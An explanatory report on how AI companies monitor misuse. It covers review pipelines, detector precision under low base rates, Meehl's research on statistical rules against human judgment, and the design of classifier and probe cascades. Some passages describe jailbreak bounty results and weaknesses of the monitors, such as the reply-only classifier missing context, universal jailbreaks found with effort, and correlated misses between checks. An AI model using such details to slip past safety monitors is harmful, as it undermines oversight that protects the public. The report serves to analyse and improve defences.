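# When human analysts should stay in the loop for AI misuse monitoring

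## How AI companies look for misuse

Misuse monitoring is an AI company's effort to find users who use its systems for fraud, hacking, weapons work, planned violence or other forbidden purposes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use software and staff to do it. A detector is any automated system that scores or flags activity as possible misuse, and an analyst is a person who judges possible misuse. Analysts see only a small fraction of the traffic because there is so much of it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's detectors must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's input and output. Psychologists, doctors and courts were arguing over versions of the question of which decisions should belong to detectors and which to analysts long before chatbots existed.

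### One conversation, from flag to arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, as cited in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and her statements were severe enough to be sent to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly, so this account of its procedure comes from the police.

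OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools it uses to flag possible misuse. Classifiers are trained to score a piece of text or activity for a defined category of harm. Reasoning models can read a whole exchange and judge it against a written policy. A detector built this way is called a model monitor. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and blocklists catch items the company has already ruled out. Flags also come from people. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions reports from users and outsiders, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds tips from intelligence partners and material on the open internet.

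A reviewer, an analyst who decides flagged cases one by one, then opens the case. At OpenAI, reviewers look at the conversation around the flagged passage and at the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer study. This step is meant to find context such as the message about the gun and the diary habit in the Florida case, which support opposite conclusions.

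OpenAI says that when a case escalated this way suggests serious real-world harm, it investigates more deeply and rates the overall risk "using structured criteria", with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. So even the stage that gets the most human attention relies partly on a fixed scheme.

Unlike reviewers, investigators follow an actor across accounts and outside sources to find out who the actor is and what else they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts. It led to a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, and operators who had disguised their Russian origins. A reviewer who saw only one request to draft a post would have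 found little to object to. At Anthropic, investigators compare accounts with typical usage, check their findings against outside reporting, and watch the forums and messaging platforms where bad actors might gather. Part of their job is to find misuse that the detectors miss, so they may start an investigation without a flag.

If an analyst finds a serious breach, the company bans the account. OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, and the company then reviews the ban. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about one reversal for every thirty appeals. In the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or a little over one for every ten appeals. There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans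 in both periods. The reversal rate may have risen because more of the later bans were wrong, or because the people reviewing appeals became more lenient. It is impossible to tell from these totals, especially as they cover every kind of breach, including use of Claude from unsupported countries, which this report does not count as misuse.

Companies refer a few cases to the police. A referral is a report that a company makes on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in Florida. This differs from answering a government's request for data, for which Anthropic normally requires valid legal process, except in emergencies that threaten death or physical harm. OpenAI refers a user when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and it does not require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026)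 points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, resulting arrests or the number of conversations behind the referrals.

Two hundred is small compared with the number of reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching, which detects images already on a list. Such a match leaves little for anyone to interpret, unlike a threat in a chat log.

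Anthropic then uses what its investigators learn to change its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and says that it regularly updates its detection methods according to how people use its models. But a company learns nothing from a conversation that no detector flags, unless an investigator or an outside tip leads to it by another route. In its work against child abuse, OpenAI states that human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that Anthropic's staff do not simply read all the unflagged conversations because there are far too many and reading them may invade users' privacy.

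### Six decisions

Whether a human should stay in the loop depends on the decision, because the monitoring pipeline contains at least six and the consequences of a mistake differ greatly between them. People who ask the question usually have only one decision in mind, often whether to ban a user or call the police, and the answer for that one does not apply to the rest.

| Decision | Question to settle | What mistakes cost |
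|---|---|---|
| Block a reply | Would this answer help someone do harm? | A harmless user goes without an answer, or a harmful one gets it |
| Flag a conversation | Does this deserve a closer look? | Analysts read private, innocent text, or a real case slips by unseen |
| Ban an account | Did this user break the rules? | An innocent person loses a tool, perhaps one needed for work, or an abuser carries on |
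| Identify who is behind it | Who controls these accounts, and what else do they run? | The company accuses the wrong people, or the same group returns under new names |
| Tell the police | Is there an imminent and credible danger to someone? | Armed officers visit a harmless person, or an attack goes ahead |
| Recognise a new scheme | Is this a kind of misuse that no policy describes yet? | The abuse goes on until somebody notices it |

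Blocking is already automated. Anthropic runs classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content immediately. In milder cases, the system adds instructions that steer Claude's answer. A reply takes seconds, so an analyst could not take part in these decisions.

It is less clear how many bans people decide. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, or about 63,000 a day. It is unlikely that a person reviewed each one, though the company does not publish the share that people decided. The distinction between blocking and banning is also changing, because a series of small automated decisions can lead to a penalty on the account. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times.

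After banning an account, a company still has to decide whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the attacker's account months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police before the attack.

### Why most flags are wrong

Four measures describe how well a detector works. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly misuse. Recall is the share of true misuse that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly misuse. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, although people often assume it does. The false positive rate is a fraction of all harmless cases and precision is a fraction of all flagged cases, so the two can differ widely when misuse is rare.

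Suppose, with invented round numbers, that users hold 100 million conversations a day and that 1,000 of them are misuse. The base rate is one in 100,000. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 of the 1,000 and misses 50. Give it a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Applied to 99,999,000 harmless conversations, that rate produces about 100,000 wrong flags. The reviewers' queue holds about 101,000 cases a day, of which 950 are right, a precision of 0.94%. The general formula is:

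precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Reading the queue at five minutes per flag takes about 8,400 hours, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for about 1,050 people every day of the year. More than 99% of what they read is harmless, and it is often private. Better recall would barely help, because a detector that caught all 1,000 cases would still have a precision of only 0.99%. The false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 105,000 harmless conversations, for half the flags to be correct.

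If 0.94% of flagged conversations are misuse, the flags are good enough for choosing what to examine next, since the detector has ruled out 99.9% of the traffic and kept nearly all the misuse. But that rate is far too low to justify a ban on a flag alone. A company that banned on every flag would cut off the users behind about 100,000 innocent conversations a day in order to stop those behind 950 bad ones.

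One remedy is to add a second detector that checks only the conversations the first has flagged. It can be slower and more expensive to run, because it handles 101,000 conversations instead of 100 million. If it keeps 95% of the true misuse that reaches it and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless conversations, about 5,900 cases remain, about 900 of them real misuse, and precision rises to 15%. Reviewing them takes about 490 hours a day, or roughly 60 people. But recall falls. The number of missed cases rises from 50 to nearly 100, because each detector misses some of the misuse.

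This calculation depends on the second detector making different mistakes from the first. An exact copy would pass every flag through and save no work, so the second detector needs something new, such as a better model or more context. For example, Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons content had flagged harmless exchanges about current events. In a second step, called hierarchical summarization, a language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This step correctly cleared the exchanges because it considered several flagged conversations together.

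Summaries can also shorten the five-minute review. In the procedure that Sumers and colleagues describe, the reviewer starts with a summary of a user's activity and reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others only if the summary suggests a violation. Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough for deciding about harm and 98% complete enough. These figures are encouraging, but they measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of misuse that the whole procedure catches.

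Precision can sometimes improve without any loss of recall. In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material to selected partner companies. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Each flag was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with the reported doubling of precision. People reviewing the flags would also have to look at roughly half as many images.

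Hardly anyone disputes that machines should do most of the sorting in queues like these, but there are four main views on who should make the final decision. Some people would let rules decide, because in decades of studies simple formulas have usually matched or beaten trained professionals who had the same facts. Others would let experts decide, at least where experience has taught them to notice things that no formula includes. A third view, the closest to the procedure OpenAI describes, is a compromise in which experts check the machine's decisions. This helps only if they correct more errors than they add. The fourth view is that people have a right to a human decision when the consequences are serious enough, such as losing an account or getting a visit from the police, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

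## The case for letting statistical rules decide

The argument for letting rules decide comes mostly from the psychologist Paul Meehl. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinical judgment with mechanical rules for forecasting what will happen to a person. Clinical judgment means combining the facts of a case in one's head, in any profession. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure, such as a formula or an algorithm, that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same problem, such as predicting parole outcomes, college grades or recovery from mental illness. By his count, the rule did as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study, and a later correction to that study's statistics turned it into a tie.

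### Combining facts and collecting them

Meehl compared ways of combining facts into a prediction, whatever the source of those facts. A formula can use a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", and a psychiatrist can weigh test scores by intuition. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, stress this because critics kept assuming that a rule can use only test results. They cite a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination, and some were highly subjective, such as whether the patient's character was "anal" or "oral" in Freud's sense. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those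 who did not improve. The hospital's psychiatrists, who discussed the patients at a conference, correctly identified 52% and 49%. The psychiatrists' figures may be too high, because the staff also judged how the treatment had turned out.

A statistical rule still needs a reviewer to collect facts, such as that a user has named a target and claims to own a gun. Clinical judgment begins when the reviewer decides what those facts mean together, and Meehl wanted to hand only that step to the rule.

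Grove and Meehl argue that using both formulas and human judgment, as people often suggest, doesn't remove the need to choose between them, because the two often disagree about a particular case. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. An AI company faces the same choice when a statistical rule and an analyst disagree about whether to ban an account.

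### The record since 1928

The earliest comparison of statistical and human prediction that Grove and Meehl know of is from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, weighting the factors equally. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for every parolee.

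In Sarbin's 1943 study, the professionals had a bigger advantage. College counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only one aptitude score and the student's high school grades. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Grove and his colleagues later searched for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule in predicting human behaviour or health. They found 136, on subjects from jaundice to business failure and football. They counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap was big enough to matter, such as 60% of forecasts right against 50%. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the rules won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 showed no clear difference. Grove and four colleagues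 published the full report in 2000, with counts of 63, 8 and 65.

Nearly half of these are ties, so saying that "formulas beat experts" overstates the results. But a tie still favors the rule, partly because the rule is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. In most of the studies, the clinicians also had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have extra information. Grove hoped that the eight exceptions would point to a field where experts do better, but they had nothing obvious in common. He and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information. More experience or training made little or no difference to how clinicians performed against the rule.

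Later reviews also favour statistical methods, though the size of the advantage varies. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health and found statistical methods about 13% more accurate, a useful but modest gain. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) studied hiring and admissions. They measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no linear relation between forecasts and outcomes and 1 means a perfect one. For job performance, the correlation was .44 when a formula combined the information about applicants and .28 when experts combined it in their heads, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

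### Why a copy of the judge can beat the judge

In most of these studies, researchers had fitted the formula to known outcomes, which gave it an advantage that might seem unfair. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a separate formula for each psychologist, which predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses in the fitting.

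For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched the true diagnoses better than the psychologist did. (Grove and Meehl slightly exaggerate in writing that it did so for all 29.) When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the margin was small, as the average correlation with the diagnoses was .28 for the psychologists and .31 for the formulas.

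It is odd that an imitation should do better than the original. The explanation lies in the lens model, a way of splitting a judge's accuracy into parts. The judge can't observe the outcome directly and sees it only through a set of signs, as if through a lens. The equation is:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.
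- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the signs predicts the outcome. It belongs to the task and not to the judge.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the signs reproduces the judge's forecasts. It falls when the judge is inconsistent.
- G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up real patterns that no weighted sum can express.

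Suppose a judge has nearly the right weights, so that G is 0.9, on a task where Re is 0.7. If Rs is 0.75 and the second half of the equation is zero, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.47. If the judge applied the same weights to every case without fail, Rs would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.63. Better weights could then raise accuracy only to 0.7, the limit for any weighted sum of these signs.

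A formula fitted to a judge makes this change. It keeps the judge's weights and removes the effects of bad days, boredom and the previous case. It also loses any insight in the second half of the equation, so the formula beats the judge only if inconsistency lowered the judge's accuracy by more than that insight raised it. Goldberg's averages allow a rough check. With G at .68, Re at .46 and Rs at .77, inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about .07. Patterns that the formula could not express raised it by a little under .05, so the psychologists' additional insight did not quite make up for their inconsistency.

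Averaging is another way to reduce inconsistency. When Goldberg pooled the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to .35, and a formula fitted to the pooled ratings did slightly worse, at .33. However, getting 29 opinions on each case is a lot of work.

Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in a large meta-analysis of lens-model studies, found strong support for Goldberg's effect and for inconsistency as its main cause. A classifier that an AI company trains on reviewers' past decisions is a much more elaborate version of Goldberg's formulas, and it could well be more accurate than a typical reviewer because it is more consistent. But it would inherit any mistake that the reviewers share. If they all treat a certain dialect as threatening, the classifier will too, and more consistently.

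### Crude weights are often enough

If the benefit came from preserving the judge's wisdom, a formula with arbitrary weights should do worse than one copied from an expert. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this. They fixed only the direction of each sign, so that a higher test score counted in a student's favour, and chose the size of every weight at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every sign the same weight. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average correlations with the true answers:

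| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged by students in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

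Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights beat both in every row. So the experts' sense of how much each sign matters added little. It mattered more to have sensible signs, know which way each one points, and add them up the same way every time.

This works because different weights often produce similar rankings. If two signs are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of .80. Fitted weights can be worse than equal ones when there are few cases to fit them to. In the study of faculty ratings, fitted weights reached .38 on new cases, against .48 for equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitting is worthwhile only with 15 or 20 cases for every sign. Suppose an AI company has 30 confirmed cases of a new fraud and ten warning signs for it. It would need at least 150 cases to justify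 fitting weights, and until then it could count the signs.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout say that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out, though they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise. Dawes says that a simple sum works well provided that each sign points the same way whatever the other signs are. Some signs of misuse don't meet this condition. Detailed questions about a lethal dose are alarming from someone who has just described a grudge but routine from someone who works for a poisons helpline. A rule can account for such combinations only if somebody has thought of them beforehand.

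### The broken leg

Meehl recognised one case where an override, a decision against what a rule or detector recommends, is clearly right. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Broken legs are so rare that nobody thought to include them in the formula, but this one will keep him from going.

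Experts tend to see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that when a clinician and a formula make the same yes-or-no forecast, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, but studies show that in general they are not. Taken together, their departures from the formula are therefore wrong at least as often as they are right.

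But Grove and Meehl admit that this doesn't prove every kind of override is a bad idea. Imagine that a reviewer disagrees with a rule in 100 cases. Ten involve a true broken leg, and the reviewer gets all ten right. The other 90 are matters of general impression, and the reviewer gets 30 right and 60 wrong. Following the reviewer every time would produce 20 more errors than following the rule, while following the reviewer only in the ten special cases would produce ten fewer. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of override. They advised allowing overrides but setting a high threshold for them.

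They also explain that the broken leg is special because anyone can confirm the cast by looking, and everybody agrees on how it affects a person's evening plans. Few facts about a user are both as easy to check and as clear in their implications. If an account flagged for writing malware belongs to a security firm that the AI company hired to test its defences, the company can check the contract, which explains the malware. The "diary" explanation in the Florida case is much weaker, because it is hard to establish that somebody really uses Claude as a diary, and people sometimes mean what they write in one. If the same kind of exception keeps turning up, it makes sense to add it to the rule.

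Experts also have trouble learning from their own overrides, because they remember the times they corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the times they introduced one. A rule's mistakes can look especially foolish. Dawes tells of a veterans' hospital that stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, though as far as he knew, nobody had found a clinician who did better.

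### Were the contests fair?

The best of Goldberg's 29 psychologists reached a correlation of .39, while a formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others reached .44. Defenders of clinical judgment often object that the studies used the wrong experts, and a university vice-president told Dawes that his research only proved he had used poor judges. Averages could hide a few brilliant judges, but Goldberg's individual results give this objection little support. Practice did not close the gap either. In an earlier experiment, Goldberg immediately told the judges whether each answer was right, 861 times, and they still fell well short of a simple formula.

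Formulas also beat most bankers at predicting bankruptcy, though bankers at first looked like an exception. Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas fitted to imitate their predictions were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then noticed that some ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, did better than either the officers or the formulas. It was right 80% of the time, and only 9 of the 43 officers beat it. However, people still had to choose the ratios, and rescaling them took someone who understood the numbers.

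These may still have been jobs in which nobody gets much chance to become skilled. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, mention early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. If experience taught the clinicians so little, their losing to statistical rules is weaker evidence that rules would also beat people in professions where experience teaches more.

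Another objection is that the tasks suited formulas because the facts came as numbers, whereas an AI company starts with a long, messy conversation. Dawes would agree that this matters, since he limits his claim to cases where the expert and the rule use the same facts in codable form. He thinks people are good at choosing and coding facts but bad at combining them. His best evidence is Einhorn's 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded their features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

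One compromise is to have the expert supply the observations and the rule make the decision. Jack Sawyer recommended this in a 1966 review, and Westen and Weinberger (2004) argued that clinicians' descriptions of patients can be reliable enough if they record them on a standard form. In misuse monitoring, a reviewer might answer set questions about whether the user has named a victim, has the means to do harm, and is plainly writing fiction. OpenAI's "structured criteria" for rating risk sound similar, but they amount to a mechanical rule only if a fixed procedure combines the answers. Meehl's objection still applies if staff use their own judgment to weigh them.

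Automation alone is not enough. Grove and Meehl point out that a computer can print an interpretation that nobody has checked against outcomes. A model monitor that classifies a conversation as dangerous has much the same problem until somebody measures how often it is right. It may not even be a mechanical rule in the strict sense, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

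Most of these studies report hit rates or correlations, which don't distinguish between missing a real danger and accusing an innocent person. Dawes replies that most choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places, for example, only needs to know which applicants are better than others, and a correlation is a good guide to that. This is a fair answer for a review queue, where the company wants to use limited staff time on the worst cases, but not for bans or calls to the police, where the company must decide how high a score has to be before it acts. A rule at least makes the company choose that cut-off openly, whereas each reviewer may have a private one.

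The studies also dealt with fairly common outcomes. Nearly half of Goldberg's patients were psychotic, and half of Libby's firms went bankrupt. Real misuse is far rarer in raw traffic, so the evidence applies better to a well-filtered queue than to the first sweep.

Averages are relevant to decisions about individuals, though some critics object that each person is unique. Grove and Meehl give the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette, who can choose a revolver with one bullet in six chambers or one with five. The choice matters even though the person will play only once. It is harder to decide which group to compare a person with. The probability that a user asking about explosives means harm depends on whether the user is classed as a member of the public, a chemistry teacher, or a chemistry teacher who has just lost a job. Narrower groups are more relevant, but they contain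 fewer past cases to learn from. Experts face the same difficulty and have usually seen fewer cases than the records contain.

Fitting a statistical rule usually requires a record of what really happened, and a company may never find out whether a banned user was dangerous. It can still build a rule from a judge's past ratings, using Goldberg's method, or by giving equal weight to each sign on a list. In the 1970s Hammond and Adelman used equal weights to settle a dispute over what bullets the Denver police should carry. Policymakers identified the effects that mattered, which were the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on how much each effect should count, so Hammond and Adelman counted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than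 the one in use and was less likely to injure them badly, and the city adopted it. This is a good way to make a decision consistent and open to argument, but without a record of outcomes, nobody can check whether a rule identifies dangerous users.

Outcomes can also change after a rule is fitted. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking a formula every few years, and note that an expert's experience goes out of date too. Their reply is reasonable when conditions change slowly, but less reassuring when the people being judged are trying to beat the rule. Burgess's parolees couldn't change their age or the crime they had committed, but a fraudster whose account has been banned can open another and change the wording.

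## What automated misuse detectors can do

Blocklists and hash-matching depend on the quality of their lists. Good lists exist for abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to matching tools from Meta and YouTube, and to lists of known images from the American clearing house and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. But new images aren't on any list, so companies also need classifiers that generalise from examples.

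Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that these classifiers can work in different ways. Some developers train them on real abuse images, which most people cannot legally possess. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. An engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out which method a vendor uses, let alone how often it fails. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about their detectors for weapons and hacking.

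### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a pair of classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's reply. They trained both on synthetic examples that followed a "constitution", a written account of what is allowed and forbidden. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

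The classifier for replies checked each reply without the prompt, so it could miss replies that look innocent until one knows the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they spent the rest of the project reducing the compute it needed.

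To compare the versions, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The testers had eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
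|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. If the rebuilt 2025 design cost about as much to run as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running Claude. Security probably also improved over the 2025 design, but counts of one, two and five are too small to rank the three newer systems. The testers also attacked different Claude models, and the bounty rules changed over time.

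The paper's abstract reports a 0.05% refusal rate, which the text compares with the 0.38% rate from 2025. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the old design refused only 0.073% of queries when the researchers rebuilt it. Both intermediate versions also refused fewer queries than the final one.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that none exists. Bounty hunters had also failed to get fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

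### A cascade, step by step

Engineers use the term "cascade" for a detector that needs little compute followed by one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the idea to Viola and Jones, who sped up object detection in images in 2001 by using a first layer that needed little compute to discard the great majority of negative examples.

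Anthropic's cascade starts with a linear probe, a detector that works on the model's internal activity instead of its words. Claude computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Dawes studied the same kind of formula with far fewer inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example. A probe on every layer of that model would weigh about 188,000 numbers per token, which takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe needs so little computation because the main model has already computed the activations.

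Training a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead concentrated training on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not block an answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. This was nearly as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

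Anthropic ran the whole cascade on real traffic in December 2025. At the rates it observed, a million queries would go through these steps:

1. The probe scores all 1,000,000 while Claude is answering.
2. About 55,000 score above the threshold, and the Haiku-based classifier rereads them.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.
4. About 500 combined scores are high enough for a refusal.

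The second stage therefore clears about 99% of what the probe flags. If the probe blocked answers by itself at that threshold, it would block far too many harmless ones, but here a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing.

If the second detector uses 1 unit of compute per query, the first uses c, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second, the average compute per query is c + e. In the earlier two-stage version, the first detector was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, with more than three-quarters used by the first stage. With a probe as the first detector, c is nearly zero and e is 0.055, so the average falls to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports.

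A cascade requires its two stages to make different mistakes, so the researchers compared the scores that different detectors gave to the same attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second, smaller language model's did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier also blocked more attacks than adding the smaller model. Weighting the scores equally was nearly optimal, which fits Dawes's findings.

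Google found similar results with its Gemini models. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, Google's probes did at least as well as a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent only 8% of traffic to Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone. Anthropic and Google have now both reached this design with different probes. Anthropic's use every layer of the model and cover the reply, while Google's use one middle layer and cover only the prompt.

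A refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refusals were right. At the invented base rate of one in 100,000 used earlier, a system that refuses 0.05% of queries would have a precision of only 2%, even with perfect recall. That may be acceptable when a wrong refusal only denies a chemistry student one answer.

### Monitors that reason from a written policy

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes a cascade of detectors. A fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a model monitor called the safety reasoner compares each reply with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks those in a high-risk category. Because the classifier checks only the topic, a virologist's ordinary work will routinely reach the safety reasoner, which has to separate it from weapons work. For its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added detectors that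 read activations. When one fires, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen until a second check clears or blocks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for a much more capable model.

The whole GPT-5.6 system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The test was deliberately difficult, with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of rarer behaviour. Recall may be higher for ordinary misuse and lower for kinds that no one at OpenAI has thought of. OpenAI did not give a false positive rate for the same test, which makes the recall hard to interpret, because a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall.

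In biology, the system caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the reply. If the two checks failed independently, and a case counted as caught when either one flagged it, both would miss only about 1.3% of cases. The system actually missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the same calculation gives about 5%, but the system missed 19.4%, hardly better than the check on replies alone. The two checks therefore seem to fail on many of the same cases, which makes a second look by a similar detector less useful than it would be if the failures were independent.

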